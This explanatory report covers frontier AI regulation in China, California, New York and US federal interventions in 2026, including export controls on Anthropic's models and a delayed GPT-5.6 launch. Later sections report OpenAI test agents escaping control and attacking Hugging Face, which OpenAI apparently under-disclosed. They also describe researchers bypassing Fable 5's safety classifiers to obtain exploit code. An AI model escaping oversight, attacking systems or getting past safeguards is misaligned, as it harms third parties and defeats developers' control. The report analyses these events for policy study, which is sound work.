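Foreign companies can face a long wait. Apple released the first Apple Intelligence features, including writing and photo-editing tools, in the United States in October 2024. MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026) reports that Apple has confirmed mainland users will get their first features in December 2026, more than two years later.

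Reviewing the product caused only part of that delay. China restricts foreign AI, so Apple had to find local partners and chose Alibaba and Baidu. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reported the first clearance in July. Apple then needed permits from the industry ministry to put Alibaba's models on its phones, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3* (2026), and the first version will still lack the new Siri. A Chinese phone maker with its own filed model would have avoided several of these steps.

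### Political content and dangerous capabilities

The national standard lists 31 kinds of risk. The first eight are classed as violations of "socialist core values" and include subverting state power, harming the national image, separatism, pornography and false information. The next nine concern discrimination, and most of the rest concern business ethics, copyright, privacy and reputation. Developers must prepare at least 50 test questions for each of the first 17 risks and 20 for each of the others.

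None of the 31 is specifically about helping someone build a biological weapon or attack a computer network, or about a model escaping human control. The national security category could cover some of this, and a chatbot that explained how to make a bomb would presumably fail. But testers who put 1,000 questions to a chatbot learn how it normally answers, not what a skilled attacker could get from it with weeks of effort, which British and American government testers try to find out. Everyone interviewed by Bit Wise expected content to be the main concern in the official tests too.

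Even the control over content is imperfect. The Decoder mentions an experiment in which Chinese models discussed topics that the Communist Party would probably prefer them to avoid.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) argues that the government could extend its existing assessment and monitoring requirements to more severe dangers. An October 2025 amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, which added language on monitoring AI risks, points in that direction. The idea is plausible because the CAC can already require access to a chatbot before its public launch, a power Britain's AI Security Institute lacks. The CAC would need different experts and much longer tests. It would also have to act earlier, since a developer can already train a dangerous model, use it internally and publish its weights without completing the filing.

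### Whether approval slowed Chinese developers

The approval requirement delayed some launches in 2023, but the evidence that it slowed development is weak. While they waited, companies could keep training and testing models, and could sell them to businesses or to customers abroad. Bit Wise suggested the procedure might push some companies towards those markets. Local governments also offset part of the cost. Pi and colleagues found that Shenzhen offers companies up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm.

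The approval rule did not stop DeepSeek from releasing R1, a model good enough to alarm its American competitors, in January 2025. When Altman warned US senators against approval rules four months later, China, America's main rival, already had one. Chinese developers might still have done better without the rule. Its effect is also hard to separate from that of American limits on advanced chips, which probably held Chinese developers back more.

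Updates seem to avoid most of the delay. DeepSeek's first registration appeared in June 2024, seven months before R1. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 lists 133 new services but only one changed filing, even though developers replace their models every few months. The national standard calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an important update, but includes no requirement to wait for officials to do the same. If companies can usually use a new model in a filed service without another review, the rule mainly delays newcomers, and an established developer's most capable model may reach the public without being tested by the CAC.

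## Frontier AI laws in California and New York

In 2024 the California legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have forbidden developers to release frontier models that posed too great a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. New York's legislature also passed a ban on risky releases and then replaced it with disclosure rules close to California's.

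### What SB 1047 would have required

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, 434 days after ChatGPT's launch. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of over $10 million. The bill would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds from 2027.

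The bill was meant to prevent "critical harm". The term included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also included harm on that scale from a model acting with little human oversight, if the same act by a person would be a serious crime. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere.

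Developers' duties started before training, when they had to protect the model against theft and misuse, write a safety protocol describing their tests, and be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly. This meant stopping the training and switching off every copy the developer controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care over safeguards. Section 22603(c) prohibited releasing the model if there was an "unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm. The same prohibition applied to internal use for anything except training, evaluation or legal compliance.

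Under this rule, the developer judged the risk itself and did not need state approval before releasing a model. It had to send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after release. If the attorney general thought the developer had misjudged the risk, he could have sued and asked a judge to order the model's withdrawal. The judge would have considered, among other things, how the developer's precautions compared with those of its competitors.

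The main fines were up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model for a first violation and 30% for later ones. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum fines would be $10 million and $30 million. These fines applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A court could also have awarded damages. The bill required yearly outside audits from 2026 and incident reports within 72 hours, and it protected employees who reported dangers.

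### The arguments and the veto

The bill's supporters included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in AI. They argued that it required little more than most leading companies had promised at the Seoul summit that May, and that a law would stop a competitor from gaining an advantage by skipping the tests. Anthropic, which had criticised an earlier version, concluded that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

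OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, as did several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. OpenAI wanted Congress to regulate frontier models instead, but Congress had not done so by December 2026.

Critics also worried about the bill's effect on downloadable models. The safety protocol had to address the risk that someone would modify a copy and make it dangerous. This was a bigger problem for Meta, which published its weights, than for OpenAI. The bill required only reasonable care, not a guarantee, but a cautious company might still have kept its weights private. Whether that is a drawback of the bill depends on how dangerous the model is.

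Another complaint was that nobody knew how to measure an "unreasonable" risk from a frontier model. Courts apply similar standards to other products, but they usually have a record of past accidents to draw on. Developers would have had to guess what a judge would accept, and some might have delayed releases as a result.

California's Assembly passed the final version of SB 1047 by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopaedia article. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of how people used them. In his view, it would have missed a small model used in a hospital or a power grid while imposing strict standards on harmless uses of a large one.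 He warned that this could give the public a false sense of security. He also wrote that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did not act.

He was right that a smaller model could be dangerous, but that is a reason to cover more models, not to leave the largest uncovered. His point about use is persuasive for a tool that screens patients or loan applicants, but less so for biological weapons, because a model that can help someone make one is dangerous wherever a company deploys it.

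### SB 53 and the launch date

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, followed the group's recommendations. A California Assembly committee analysis called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its duties began on 1 January 2026, 1,128 days after ChatGPT's launch. That was five months after the EU's duties for general-purpose models began, but seven months before the European Commission could enforce them.

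SB 53 kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations, so Newsom's objection to using size as the measure also applies to the law he signed. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may in future pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The heaviest duties fall on large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they identify and reduce catastrophic risks, and review it every year. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, the framework must also assess risks from the developer's internal use of its models. The law firm Latham & Watkins adds that developers must regularly send summaries of these assessments to the state.

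Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it releases a new frontier model. The report covers the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its risk assessments and say how much it involved outside evaluators.

A compliant developer can therefore choose its own launch date. If its model is ready on 1 March, it can publish the report on its website that morning and launch immediately. No official has to read the report first, and the law has no provision for rejecting it.

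A large developer's own framework can still constrain it, because SB 53 requires the developer to follow the framework it publishes. If the developer promises a safeguard before release, launching without it may break the law. The developer can avoid this by promising less or changing the framework, but it must publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

SB 53 requires developers to report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It defines these incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. Loss of control over a model, for example, counts if it causes death or bodily injury. Nobody was physically hurt when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so OpenAI may not have had to report the attack on that ground.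 SB 1047 would have covered cases where a model acted on its own initiative and demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, a description that fits the attack much better.

The law also forbids developers from punishing employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger. Large developers must give employees a way to raise concerns anonymously, according to the law firm O'Melveny. The maximum fine is $1 million, as BillTrack50 notes, and only the attorney general can seek it. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, that is 0.2% of a year's revenue. Bad publicity and the risk of other lawsuits are probably stronger deterrents.

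### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, in June 2025, while California was still debating SB 53. O'Melveny described the two bills' approaches as similar. But unlike SB 53, the New York bill barred a large developer from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as biological weapons.

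Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislative leaders on substantial changes. A New York governor can't rewrite a bill before signing it, so she signed the June text and the legislature passed the agreed amendments in 2026. The June text included the ban on unreasonably risky releases, which the amendments removed. No authority appears to have enforced the ban in the meantime.

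Hochul said the agreement built on California's framework and would create a common standard for the two states. The amended act uses most of SB 53's definitions and, like SB 53, requires developers to publish a framework and to report on each new model. It also creates an office in New York's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers, and gives them less time than SB 53 does to report incidents.

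| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on unreasonably risky releases | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of computing cost | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of computing cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |
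| Duties begin | Never | 1 January 2026 | 90 days after signing | 1 January 2027 |

New York's duties will begin 1,493 days after ChatGPT's public release. They are unlikely to change much for a company that already complies in California, except that it will have to report incidents sooner. Keeping the ban could have given the state more influence over releases, especially since a developer would find it hard to offer a hosted model everywhere in the United States except New York.

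### The executive order against state laws

President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on 11 December 2025, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act. In it, he told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the ones it considered onerous. States with listed laws could lose some federal broadband funding. He also asked his advisers to propose a federal law overriding state AI rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

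The order cited a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination as an example of what it opposed. A frontier safety law like SB 53 is a less obvious target because it does not regulate what a model says or which decisions a business makes with it. The Justice Department could still argue that one state's rules burden interstate trade, because a developer cannot easily publish a safety framework for California alone.

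An executive order cannot repeal a state law. SB 53 took effect as planned three weeks after the order, and New York went ahead with its act. No court appears to have suspended either law because of the order. The threat to funding may have discouraged other states, but Illinois has since adopted a frontier law too. The order may also have made New York more willing to copy California's wording, since matching laws weaken the complaint about a patchwork of state rules. But the industry was pressing Hochul to do that anyway.

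### Enforcing SB 53

*California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps*, by Hirst and Hossain, reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, planned to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists" to help enforce the state's new laws. The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex.

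The dispute was over what OpenAI's own framework required. OpenAI had treated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The watchdog said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting against its developer's intentions, which OpenAI had not put in place. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company was "confident in our compliance".

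If the watchdog's reading was correct, SB 53 should have delayed the release until the safeguards were ready. But OpenAI had written the ambiguous sentence, interpreted it in its own favour and launched on the date it chose. As of December 2026, Bonta does not appear to have fined OpenAI over the release, or to have fined any other developer under SB 53. To affect a launch through the law, an attorney general needs frameworks precise enough for a judge to determine when a company has broken its promise, and companies have little reason to write them that way.

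### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in September 2026 and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of the month (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued the company in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November.

The front page of the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* from the California Attorney General's Office cites two much older laws, the state's Unfair Competition Law and a Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Because breaking another statute can count as an unlawful practice, the state could also use this law to raise a violation of SB 53. A public nuisance is an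 interference with rights that a community shares, as when a factory pollutes a river.

According to California's complaint, OpenAI told the public that it tested models under strict control, but removed safeguards during experiments and missed signs that its agents had escaped. About 700 agents then attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days, and OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. The state also says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

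CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports a further accusation that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out for a problem every major laboratory had identified (*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). He said OpenAI had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

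The state wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, end the nuisance, return money it obtained improperly and give up any profits from the violations. It also asks for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. The total would depend on how the court counted violations: one per defendant for each of 80 incidents would come to $400,000, while one per defendant for each of a million misled Californians would come to $5 billion.

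The orders could matter more than the money because they could delay OpenAI's next release. A judge might require properly isolated test environments and constant monitoring, and might forbid certain experiments until OpenAI had both in place. Although the case concerns testing, not launches, a developer can't responsibly finish a model without testing it. The Federal Trade Commission relied on an old law in much the same way for its 2012 order against Facebook, but that order did little to slow new features.

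### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI filed a far more drastic suit in the same court. They want a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new AI models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

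The groups' *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the companies' own warnings. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25%, and an Anthropic filing warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices the groups call unlawful, including developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control. The groups also argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance.

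Private plaintiffs cannot collect penalties or damages under the Unfair Competition Law, but a court can grant them an injunction. They must first show that they lost money or property. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the dangers of AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from a doctors' association suing the insurer Aetna, so the groups may well meet this requirement.

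Winning the injunction will be much harder. Executives' forecasts are evidence that the companies know of a danger, but they do not establish that every new model is unlawful. The companies can also point out that California considered banning unreasonably risky releases in 2024, and that its lawmakers instead passed a disclosure law, SB 53, the following year. The groups can reply that SB 53 never declared such releases lawful. Even a judge who accepted their case would probably prohibit specific practices, such as testing hacking agents with internet access, rather than order a halt for five companies.

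Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June over alleged harm to ChatGPT's users, according to his office's announcement, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. In September he asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. That motion was still pending in mid-November, according to a Reuters report relayed by Bot Mutiny. An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. OpenAI attributed the pause to a research model gaining limited internet access, so the motion may have had little to do with it.

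## US government intervention in model releases in 2026

In June 2026 the federal government forced two of Anthropic's models offline and delayed the public launch of one of OpenAI's, although Congress had passed no law on frontier AI. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic, while White House officials asked OpenAI to wait. Both interventions arose from concern about a model that Anthropic had decided that spring not to release publicly.

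### Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April and restricted it to chosen organisations because it was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Members of its access programme, Project Glasswing, were to use Mythos models for defence. Attackers could use the same skill, but a limited release gives defenders a head start. They need it because they have to write a fix, test it and get everyone to install it, while an attacker may need only one flaw that somebody has left unfixed.

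According to NHPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026), the announcement alarmed Washington and Silicon Valley and led the White House, which had resisted AI safety rules, to support some. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called CAISI's new testing agreements that May a sharp change from the administration's earlier approach.

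The administration also limited how widely Anthropic could distribute Mythos Preview. *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the company had not said whether it would challenge the government's authority to impose the limit. Anthropic announced wider access on 2 June. That expansion may have been the first frontier release that the federal government delayed, but this is hard to confirm because no original date was published.

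### Executive Order 14409

Officials spent weeks arguing over how strict and how compulsory a testing programme should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*. One draft order would have given the government up to 90 days of access to a model before release. The White House withdrew it on 21 May, and on 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which cut the period to 30 days. For developers that replace their models every few months, 90 days could be a large part of a model's time at the frontier.

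Section 3 of the order gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the programme. They had to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability and decide what result would make a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials.

This approach covers a small model that is unusually good at hacking, unlike the training compute thresholds in Biden's order and the EU's AI Act. But a developer can calculate its own training compute, whereas it can't check its model against a classified threshold unless officials share the result. The order also would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

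The agencies also had to design the voluntary framework for early access. Under it, a developer can ask in advance whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days with a covered model, and help choose the trusted partners who get it next. The White House set the 30 days to run before release to those partners, so the public could wait longer. If the government had the model for 30 days and the partners then had it for two weeks, the public could wait 44 days.

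Section 3(c) is narrower than it seems, because it says only that section 3 does not authorise compulsory licensing or preclearance. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws and says that the order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. A developer facing compulsory restrictions under another law therefore could not have used section 3(c) to stop them. Anthropic faced such restrictions ten days later.

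### Fable 5, from 9 June to 1 July

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Nolan (2026) noted in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that the company had initially considered Mythos too dangerous to release.

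Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. The government received a report of this. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a similar Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to take Fable off the market voluntarily.

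The Commerce Department's letter arrived on the afternoon of Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, in the United States or abroad, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), a law firm's analysis. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off all users, including Americans.

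Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. More than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated. After a G7 summit in France that month, Trump said Anthropic was no longer a national security threat, according to RUSI. News then emerged that the company and the White House were working on a way to grade the severity of flaws in AI models. On 23 June the company Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in a federal court in Washington.

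On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a selected group, which Bove describes as more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Lutnick wrote of "significant progress" in the negotiations in his letter, quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*. He lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, after 18 days, and the public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days without it.

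The government continued to influence access to Mythos 5 after the controls ended. On 30 June Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with officials on access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

### How dangerous was the weakness?

Anthropic and the government disagreed about what the Amazon report showed. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Sacks said the weakness enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and accused Anthropic of putting a consumer product ahead of safety. He said the government used export controls reluctantly and as a last resort.

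In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had provided only verbal evidence. The company said the demonstration had found a few minor, already known flaws. It objected that the order followed no transparent legal process, but did not oppose in principle a government power to block releases. Amodei had argued for such a power in an essay published days before the letter, saying it should be based on third-party assessments and protected against political favouritism.

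Fable 5 uses classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers and block those that look like potentially harmful hacking. Because classifiers make mistakes, Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests as well, so a technique that gets past them may only let harmless requests through. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) places the Amazon finding in this category. Thousands of hours of testing before launch had not found the most serious kind of bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

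Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models, and several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even Anthropic's small, cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. This is strong evidence that the reported incident gave attackers nothing new, although it comes from a company that wanted its product back. Anthropic also reported that CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong.

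But officials had to decide before most of this testing took place. A bypass found within three days of launch could have been the first sign of a more general weakness, and officials may have had intelligence they could not share. That would justify a short suspension while experts examined the report. An 18-day suspension is harder to justify if much weaker models, which remained on sale, could do the same things.

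### Whether using a chatbot is an export

The Commerce Department relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations, which let it send a company an "is informed" letter. Such a letter immediately requires the company to get a licence for a particular kind of export. The department had previously used these letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the letter to Anthropic the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

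The rule formally required a licence from the department before foreign users could have Fable 5. But the model was already on the market and Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones, so in practice the rule let the department stop access for everyone.

American export law covers some transfers that never cross a border. If a company in California gives controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the same building, the law can treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export". However, the transfer has to release the technology itself. Handing over a model's weights would probably count. Fable 5 users receive only answers to their questions, not the weights or source code.

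Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the department's case weak. The department explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology. It has also traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. One regulation cited in the letter covers military-intelligence uses by users from specific countries, including China and Russia. But the letter applied to foreign nationals from all countries, and it did not say which of those uses the models enabled.

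The department could reply that access to a model is a way of copying it. In a process called distillation, a rival sends a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused Chinese developers of this. The essay compares distillation to working out a program's source code from the version that runs on a computer. Engineers can sometimes do this, but the rules exclude that version from deemed exports. If such laborious copying does not turn a program into controlled technology, distillation probably should not do so for a chatbot.

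Before the letter was public, Rozenshtein, a law professor, wrote that the legal basis was at least plausible. He suggested that the government might treat some of a model's answers as controlled technology, such as answers that helped an adversary build tools for a cyberattack. That theory supports restricting dangerous answers better than it supports banning all use by foreigners. He also noted that the House had passed a bill in January to extend export controls to remote access, which would hardly have been necessary if existing law clearly covered it.

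Alasdair Phillips-Robins, a former Commerce Department adviser, went further, writing that the letter was "so badly drafted it might not restrict API/chatbot access at all", according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*. If he was right, Anthropic could lawfully have kept Fable 5 running. But violating export controls can bring criminal penalties, and Anthropic could not reasonably have tested his theory in the 90 minutes it had to decide. The department withdrew the controls a week after Legion Legaltech sued, apparently before any court had ruled on them.

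### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported technique, and says it does so in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The new classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often than before.

According to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, Anthropic committed to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious activity, and work with it on standards for current and future releases. In its own, more specific announcement, Anthropic promised officials expanded early access to models that significantly advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It also offered computing power for the government testers' research and staff to work alongside them.

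The company began drafting a common scale for bypass techniques with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would rate each technique on how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. The Amazon finding would presumably score low on the first measure, since Anthropic said weaker models could do the same. A shared scale might have shortened the dispute in June, but it would not have settled who decides what score justifies withdrawing a model.

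Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that the letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives the company no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic therefore has a good reason to show officials its next model early, even though such access is voluntary under Executive Order 14409.

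### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been discussing GPT-5.6 with the administration since before Anthropic's models went offline. On 24 June Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick, who wanted to be sure all the relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model. The next day, news broke that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to release the model first to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. Its source said the government acted because the model had "Mythos-like" abilities.

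The limited preview opened on 26 June, the same day the government let Mythos 5 return to selected organisations. OpenAI told the government who was taking part, but wrote that such a process should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from developers, companies and cyber defenders. OpenAI also said the model had not reached the company's own "critical" category for hacking in its tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version, found flaws in the Chromium and Firefox browsers but did not produce a complete working attack on its own.

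CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer officials' questions. On Tuesday 7 July, a source told Axios that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI announced that night that the model would open to the public on Thursday 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* also quoted a White House official who said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing of releases was entirely up to the companies.

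The denial was correct about the law, since no statute or order required OpenAI to wait and the company could have opened the model to everyone on 26 June without penalty. But OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a request and then lose its product. It might have cooperated anyway, since its talks with officials had begun earlier.

GPT-5.6 is a clear case of government intervention delaying a release, because OpenAI itself linked the restriction to the government's request. The public launch came 13 days after the preview and 1,317 days after ChatGPT's launch. OpenAI also gave other reasons for a phased release, including uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools, so it might have held a shorter preview even without the request. The delay probably had some benefits. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* reports Altman saying that OpenAI made "many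 changes" after discussions with the administration, although he did not list them publicly.

| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government did | Required a licence for foreign users | Required a licence for foreign users | Asked for a limited release |
| Legal force | Binding, with criminal penalties | Binding, with criminal penalties | None |
| Stage | Three days after public launch | Three days after limited release | Before public launch |
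| Length of interruption or delay | 19 days | 14 days for the first US organisations | 13 days |
| Who had access meanwhile | Nobody outside the government's control | Nobody, then selected US organisations | Selected partners |

The request delayed GPT-5.6 for almost as long as the binding order interrupted Fable 5, but it was much less disruptive. Fable 5's customers had already built the model into their products and lost access to it in one evening, whereas most of OpenAI's customers kept using GPT-5.5 until GPT-5.6 arrived. Strictly speaking, only GPT-5.6's release was delayed, since Anthropic released Fable 5 on the day it chose.

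### The August framework

Agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this but would not describe the framework's contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the text with staff from a larger group of companies, including Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that those at the meeting agreed to the arrangement.

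The executive order made the tests and the threshold classified, but it did not require the framework to be secret. The framework was supposed to cover matters including how officials protect a developer's intellectual property and which trusted partners get early access to a model. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

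Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy around the evaluation framework "baffling" (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). Keeping the threshold classified is easier to defend, because developers could use published hacking tests to score just below it, and an adversary could learn from them what the NSA worries about. Neither argument applies to the rules on confidentiality or the number of days officials may keep a model.

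Smaller developers objected that they did not know the rules their largest competitors knew. In September a coalition from the left and right called for the rules to be published, and Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had mostly left open-source developers out of the preview. A start-up can't plan a launch around a review if it doesn't know what would trigger one or how long it would take.

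CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for the documents and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The Office of the National Cyber Director refused to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

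Test results have also become harder to find. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that officials told CAISI in June to pause public reports of its model reviews while they implemented the executive order. The administration has since renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had recently been answering informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

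Officials also told companies that the framework did not yet cover models with downloadable weights, although they were considering extending it, according to Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*. Early review matters most for these models because downloaded copies cannot be recalled, whereas the government had already shown that it could take hosted models offline after launch.

### The September accord

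On 29 September Trump signed an accord at the White House with Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies agreed to strengthen their internal controls, have an independent outside auditor assess those controls, and set up board committees to consider the auditors' reports. According to the accord, it might make sense to turn these steps into law "over time".

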